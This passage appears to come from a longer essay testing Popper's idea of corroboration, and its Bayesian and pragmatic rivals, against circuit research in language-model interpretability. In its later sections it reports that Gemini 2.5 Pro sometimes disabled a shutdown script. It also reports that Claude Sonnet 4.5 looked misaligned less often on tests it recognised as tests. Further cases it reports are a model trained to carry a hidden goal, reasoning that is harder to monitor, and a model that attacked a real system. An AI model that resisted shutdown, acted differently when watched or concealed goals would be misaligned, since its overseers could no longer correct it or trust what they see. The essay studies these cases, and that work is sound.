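The replacement model limits the test further. It does not reproduce the original activations perfectly, and the graph includes the difference only as unexplained error. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does. The researchers made their interventions in the original model, so a success is evidence about Claude itself. But the graph may omit a second mechanism that the transcoders failed to capture, and when an intervention fails, either the hypothesis or the replacement model could be wrong.

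## Objections to corroboration as the standard for acceptance

People accept a circuit hypothesis to use it, for example to predict the network's behaviour on new prompts or find the cause of a fault. Corroboration is only a record of how the hypothesis did in past tests. Some philosophers object that such a record gives no reason to expect further success, and others that probability already does everything corroboration does. Within interpretability, some researchers think a young field needs observation more than tests, or that results on practical tasks are the better standard.

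### Predicting new inputs from old tests

The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon argues in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that Popper never explained why anyone should act on a well-tested theory. He describes a physicist who bet a flight attendant that a child's helium balloon would move forward when their plane accelerated. It did, which refuted the theory that every loose object in the cabin moves backwards. A false prediction can be valuable for testing a theory, but anyone who bets on it loses.

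Popper's account suits people who test theories better than people who have to act on them. He recommends acting on the theory that has best survived testing, yet he also insists that corroboration is a report on a theory's past performance and does not predict its future performance. Salmon finds these two positions hard to reconcile. Refutation eliminates some generalisations, but infinitely many others fit everything observed so far and make different predictions.

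The same difficulty arises for circuits. Suppose every prompt used to test the IOI circuit was shorter than 30 tokens. One hypothesis is that GPT-2 Small uses the circuit's 26 heads for IOI sentences of any length. Another is that it uses them up to 30 tokens and different heads for longer sentences. Both hypotheses have passed the same tests, but they make different predictions about a 40-token prompt. The second looks contrived, but Popper's theory gives no reason to think that contrived hypotheses are wrong more often about untested cases.

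Hilary Putnam made a similar objection from scientific practice in *The 'corroboration' of theories* (1979; first published in 1974). When scientists call a law well corroborated, they suggest that it is likely to pass further tests, and each application of the law is such a test. If they meant only that it had passed earlier tests, Putnam argued, science would be of no practical importance, because scientists would never tell anyone that a theory was safe to use.

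In 1974 Lakatos argued for repairing Popper's theory with a "whiff" of inductivism, a principle that better corroborated theories are generally closer to the truth. He considered this principle an unprovable conjecture, but thought that without it the rules of science would be like the rules of a game, in which winning has no connection to learning about the world.

#### The replies of Popper, Watkins and Miller

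John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, replied to Salmon in 1968 with the case of a person who must act on one of two hypotheses, with equal stakes either way. Watkins thought it rational to choose the better corroborated one, since the person has "nothing else to go on". Salmon points out that the person could also flip a coin, or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters. If Watkins meant that there is no other *rational* basis for the choice, he assumed that corroboration is a rational basis, which is what he had to show.

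Popper endorsed Watkins's answer and added that we should not *rely* on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is reliable, but should *prefer* the best-tested theory as a basis for action, because nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon replied that this comparison justifies nothing unless critical discussion has some rational bearing on prediction. If no method had any, the same argument would equally support the predictions in fortune cookies, since nothing would be more rational than they are.

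Popper also argued that theories can be used to make predictions but statements about their corroboration cannot. Salmon agrees, but argues that the advice to act on well-corroborated theories still determines which predictions people use. He compares it to a "No smoking" sign, which makes no claim about the future but still affects what people do in the room. The advice therefore needs a defence, which a list of past successes does not provide.

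Salmon suspected that the missing defence lay in Popper's realism, which includes the belief that the world has regularities. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a reply from a defender of Popper, answers that realism is a conjecture, to be kept as long as it withstands criticism. This is consistent with Popper's rejection of induction, but practical predictions then rest on an unproved assumption about the world, which is close to what Lakatos had asked for. Popper conceded in 1974 that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in his view that a theory's precise successes would be an improbable coincidence if the theory contained no truth.

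David Miller, who worked with Popper, goes further and rejects the demand for justification altogether. On his view, a person needs a true hypothesis, which gives true predictions whether or not anyone had good reason to trust it. Tests help by removing false hypotheses, but surviving them does not make the remaining hypotheses any better justified.

Miller's position avoids Salmon's circle, but it offers little help to someone who has to choose between two unrefuted hypotheses, beyond the advice to run another test. This is often good advice for circuits, since anyone who doubts that a hypothesis holds on 40-token prompts can write some and run them in minutes. It doesn't help when testing has to stop before use begins, as when a company releases a model to millions of people whose prompts it has not seen.

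### When the network is fixed

Salmon's objection concerns laws of nature, which apply to times and places nobody can inspect. A trained network is an easier subject because its weights stay the same unless somebody changes them, researchers can read all of them, and the same input gives the same activations apart from small rounding differences.

Researchers can run the network on every input in a finite set, or prove a bound on its accuracy, as Gross and colleagues did. Either result follows from the weights by calculation. Relying on it tomorrow requires only the assumption that the computer will still work, which is not the weak point that critics of Popper see in his theory.

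Exhaustive testing could settle part of the IOI claim. Fifteen templates and 9,900 ordered pairs of different names give 148,500 sentences, with the place and object held fixed. Running them all would show exactly how well the 26 heads reproduce the model's answers on those sentences under a given ablation. But nobody accepts the circuit only for those 15 templates. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about $3 \times 10^{70}$ sequences of 15 tokens, and no simple rule identifies the ones that contain an indirect object.

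Random sampling closes part of this gap. Suppose researchers draw 300 prompts at random from a large collection and the circuit agrees with the model on all of them. If the circuit disagreed with the model on 1% of the collection, the probability of 300 agreements would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the sample is random but not that nature is uniform, and its conclusion applies only to the collection sampled.

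The remaining reliance problem is how to justify generalizing from that collection to the prompts people will write. Test scores alone cannot justify this generalization, which assumes that the new prompts resemble the old ones in every respect that affects the mechanism. Unlike Lakatos's general principle, this assumption is specific enough that researchers can try to refute it, for example by testing longer prompts or prompts from another source.

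Checking every input also settles fewer questions than it seems to. Even an exact faithfulness score leaves open what the heads do.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians treat support as a matter of probability, and they can explain the value of severe tests without a separate notion of corroboration. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after a test, its posterior, as

$$p(h,eb) = \frac{p(e,hb)\,p(h,b)}{p(e,b)}$$

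An unexpected success raises the posterior more than an expected one because the probability of the result given background knowledge is in the denominator of Bayes' theorem. In the earlier example, the hypothesis about 26 heads has a prior probability of 0.01. Its posterior is about 0.011 after passing the lenient test ($p(e,b) = 0.9$) and 0.5 after passing the severe one ($p(e,b) = 0.02$). Popper's measure $C$ ranks the two tests in the same order, with values of 0.05 and 0.97.

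A false hypothesis would have passed the lenient test about 90% of the time, so a pass was only 1.1 times as probable if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. This likelihood ratio was 99 for the severe test, which a false hypothesis would have passed about 1% of the time. Bayesians can treat a search in the same way. If the best of 5,000 circuits passed, but at least one would almost certainly have passed even if all were wrong, the ratio is close to 1 and the posterior hardly changes.

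Salmon himself favoured this approach. His *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* criticises the traditional scheme, in which scientists deduce a prediction from a hypothesis and count a success as confirmation. That scheme leaves out other hypotheses that might explain the same result and how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with, both of which Bayes' rule includes. This criticism applies less to Popper's theory, since $C$ also depends on how probable the result was without the hypothesis.

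#### Where the two measures part

The posterior and $C$ can move in opposite directions when a hypothesis's prior probability changes. If the prior is 0.1 instead of 0.01 and the severe test is unchanged, the posterior after a pass rises from 0.5 to 0.92. $C$ falls from 0.97 to 0.88, because the pass is less surprising and the hypothesis adds less to what investigators already thought likely. Someone deciding whether to act on the circuit will want to know that the hypothesis is now more probable, which $C$ is not designed to measure.

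They also part over how much a claim asserts. Let $h$ be the detailed claim that the S-Inhibition Heads turn the Name Movers away from the repeated name, and let $v$ be the vaguer claim that the S-Inhibition Heads matter to the task. If $h$ is true, so is $v$, so $v$ can never be the less probable of the two, whatever the evidence. Now let the evidence be that inverting the heads' signals makes the model prefer the wrong name. With illustrative numbers, and a probability of 0.05 for this result on background knowledge alone, the comparison looks like this:

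| | Detailed claim $h$ | Vague claim $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the result if the claim is true | 1 | 0.15 |
| Probability after the test | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Popper's $C$ | 0.91 | 0.59 |

After the test, the vague claim is three times as probable as the detailed one, but the detailed claim is better corroborated because only it implied the result. As with Maxwell's and Fresnel's theories, a rule of accepting the most probable claim would favour the one with less content.

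Bayesians can answer this too, by measuring support as the change in a probability rather than the final probability. The test multiplied the probability of $h$ by 20 and that of $v$ by 3, which agrees with Popper's ranking. Measuring the change in absolute terms reverses the ranking, since $h$ gained 0.19 and $v$ gained 0.40. Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi developed another option, which treats acceptance as a decision in which a true and informative claim is worth more than a true and vague one. The probabilities then measure the risk of error, and the value placed on information determines how much risk is worth taking.

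So Bayesian tools can reproduce most of what Popper wanted from corroboration. But neither the posterior nor $C$ is a good standard for acceptance by itself, because the posterior favours vague claims and $C$ can be high for a hypothesis that is as likely to be false as true. In practice, calculating either one requires the same experiments on rival circuits to estimate $p(e,b)$.

#### Evidence that everyone already knows

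The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a difficulty for Bayesians in 1980. If scientists already know that $e$ is true, then $p(e,b) = 1$, and by Bayes' rule learning $e$ again doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis. Yet Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades, supported general relativity.

Some Bayesians reply that $p(e,b)$ should be the probability that $e$ would have had if nobody had known it. Daniel Garber suggested instead that Einstein's theory became more probable in 1915 because of the discovery that it implied Mercury's orbit. Popper's measure has the same problem, since $C$ is zero when the background knowledge contains the evidence, and it needs the same kind of repair, which is to leave $e$ out of $b$. The problem of old evidence is therefore a poor reason to prefer one measure to the other.

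### Exploration before hypotheses

The severity of a test depends on background knowledge, and a new field has little of it. Researchers who don't know what attention heads normally do can't judge how surprising it is that one of them copies names. Demanding severe tests at that stage might only lead researchers to test crude hypotheses rigorously when they could be looking for better ones.

In *Zoom In* (2020), the essay that set out the programme of studying circuits, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described interpretability as a field that does not yet have a paradigm. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used that term for a shared body of achievements from which researchers learn what to study, how to study it and what counts as success. Olah and colleagues suggested studying networks as biologists study organisms, looking closely at individual neurons and connections much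 as early microscopists looked at cells.

Kuhn also challenges Popper more generally. Once a field has a paradigm, Kuhn argued, scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within it, and they blame a failure on the scientist before they blame the theory. Severe tests of basic assumptions are rare, and science might make less progress if they were common, because researchers would keep abandoning ideas before working out what they could do. He thought that scientists choose between theories by several values, including simplicity and how much new research a theory makes possible. *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* interprets this as an attempt to identify more of what goes into a rational choice, not as a denial that the choice is rational.

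Popper's defenders can accept most of this by distinguishing proposing a hypothesis from accepting it. Popper set no rules for how people come up with theories. He did doubt that observation could come first. To show why, he would tell students to write down what they observed, and they would ask what he wanted them to observe. But a vague interest in what a neuron responds to is enough to guide a search, and Popper's theory doesn't require a sharp prediction at that point. *Zoom In* doesn't really oppose Popper's view either, since it presents falsifiable claims as the advantage of treating interpretability as a natural science.

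Popper's own terms separate acceptance from pursuit less clearly. For him, accepting a theory means selecting it for further criticism, which is close to what a researcher does when choosing which lead to follow. The philosopher Larry Laudan later distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, and his terms fit circuit research better. A hypothesis can be worth a month's work because it is new and easy to test, even if it has not yet passed any tests.

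#### A pattern seen once

One example in *Zoom In* shows the risk of treating a proposal as a result. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features together and recovers them later. Cammarata now thinks they were wrong, because superposition requires something in later layers to recover the car feature from the dog neurons, and he reports that nothing does. He has never seen another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

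The evidence for superposition does not depend on this one circuit, because other researchers have since studied superposition in small artificial networks. But the case shows that much of a field can accept a hypothesis because of an observation before anyone checks what the hypothesis implies. This hypothesis implied something definite about later neurons, and *Zoom In* itself recommended testing such implications.

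Cammarata's alternative is riskier in one respect. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run short of neurons, smaller networks should contain more arbitrary mixtures. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. But his alternative also allows a neuron to acquire related "offshoots", which makes it hard to refute, because with enough ingenuity almost any two concepts can count as related. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

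Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B has the same weakness. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, but acknowledges that the figure depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing". To test how much the word "related" excludes, judges who cannot see the neurons could try to tell real offshoots from randomly paired concepts. Cammarata rightly calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

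#### Exploring first and validating later

Some teams already organise their research along these lines. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then trying to show that the resulting insight makes something possible on an objective task. It describes Lindsey's team at Anthropic as even more exploratory, pursuing interesting behaviours with whatever tools seem promising and using objective tasks mainly as a final check.

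The Google DeepMind team lets researchers choose a task after they have had the insight. This is harmless if they choose the task before they know how the insight performs on it. If they try several tasks and report only the one that worked, the success has the same problem as a circuit that a search selected for its score. The two-week limit is meant to stop people from spending months on ideas that lead nowhere. An idea dropped because of this limit has not failed a test, and another team may reasonably take it up.

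### Judging interpretability by its uses

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should measure progress by results on proxy tasks, which they can study today and which stand in for a real goal, such as detecting deception in future models. The Google DeepMind team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it measured how accurately autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but found in hindsight that improvements on this measure had taught it little about whether the features were useful.

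The team learned more from a task. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would keep working better than an ordinary probe when the data changed, but the classifier mostly did not. This was a risky prediction in Popper's sense, and its failure was one reason the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. The post also counts a falsifiable prediction about a mechanism as a possible proxy task, so the pragmatic standard and Popper's overlap more than one would expect from their slogans.

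#### What a win over a baseline tests

Much of the pragmatic case depends on comparisons with simple baselines, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. Beating a baseline can be a very severe test of the claim that a method works better than prompting on a certain task, because a useless method would seldom win by a clear margin on fresh data. But it may barely test the claim that the method works because a network contains a particular mechanism.

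Suppose an intervention based on a correct circuit beats the baseline 60% of the time, and one based on a wrong circuit beats it 40% of the time because it still changes something relevant. If the circuit had an even chance of being correct, a win raises that chance only to 60%, and a loss lowers it to 40%. An intervention based on a correct circuit may lose because the baseline is very good, or because knowing how a model adds numbers doesn't necessarily help anyone improve its arithmetic.

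In the post's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This is strong evidence that the zero rate was misleading, but weaker evidence that the direction represents "this is a test". The same increase might occur if the direction represented artificial-looking text, or if subtracting it loosened the model's restraint in general. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test cases where their predictions differ, such as real requests that look artificial.

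Simple methods can also provide severe tests. The Google DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down while it was working through mathematics problems. The model might have had a drive for self-preservation, or it might have been confused about which of two instructions had priority. When the team added a statement that allowing the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. A strong drive to avoid shutdown would probably have produced some further resistance, so the experiment could have counted against the confusion hypothesis. The experiment didn't involve the model's internals, and it doesn't support any claim about a circuit.

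Some tasks come closer to testing understanding itself. In an exercise that the post cites, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. Researchers are unlikely to guess such a goal, so finding it is good evidence that they can uncover goals of that kind with their tools. To show that a particular tool helped, they would also have to be compared with people working without it.

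The post acknowledges that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only responds when a model openly reasons about lying would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases and fail against real deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique, adds that comparisons with black-box methods distort which interpretability methods survive. Interpretability methods carry extra burdens, so researchers keep whichever ones perform well enough in the comparison, whether or not they have helped explain the model. This warning about incentives is fair, but it doesn't justify exempting a method from the comparison when its advocates recommend it for practical use.

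#### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presents as his personal opinion. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger often shows at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working. A good score on today's task doesn't show when a method will stop working, so the usefulness standard also leaves people unsure when they can rely on the method.

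Gao thinks ambitious research has good ways to measure progress. One is to replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its label, and another is to apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. In each case, the model should perform as well as before. He reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

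A test that every account fails can refute claims of complete understanding, but it cannot show which of two incomplete accounts is better. This is a difficulty for any standard that consists only of passing severe tests. Gao also points to the effect of stricter tests on careers, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test gets less impressive results than one who keeps the old test. He asks the field to give more credit for rigour. Reporting a test's severity next to its score would help readers see that a modest result on a hard test may be worth more than a high one on an easy test.

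Gao's own example comes from models his team trained from scratch to have sparse connections. Their circuits explain behaviours about as complex as the IOI task with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the IOI circuit has 26 whole heads of 64 channels each and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The ablation was also stricter than Wang and colleagues', because it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training data instead of over similar prompts. Gao says the comparison is not quite like for like, because his team built models to be easy to interpret and did not explain an existing one.

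A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is a coherent goal, because models contain far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and an answer to even one question about a model could be wrong because of structure elsewhere in the model. The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that suppress the correct answer. If the goal is only useful partial answers, the ambitious programme differs little from the pragmatic one.

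#### Monitoring and finding causes

Anthropic's team now also favours work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says one reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the low-effort baselines in the pragmatic programme, so methods that inspect activations may now outperform it where they previously did not, even if the methods themselves have not improved.

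The two main uses that Lindsey describes need different evidence. A monitor that reads activations has to catch misbehaviour on new cases without too many false alarms, and its users can accept it on that record even if nobody knows exactly what it detects. Investigators who ask why a model attacked a real computer system have to identify the cause. Retraining might stop the attacks whether the model had misunderstood its instructions or had ignored evidence that the system was real. In that case, a successful fix would not show which explanation was right, and investigators would still need an experiment whose result depends on which one is.
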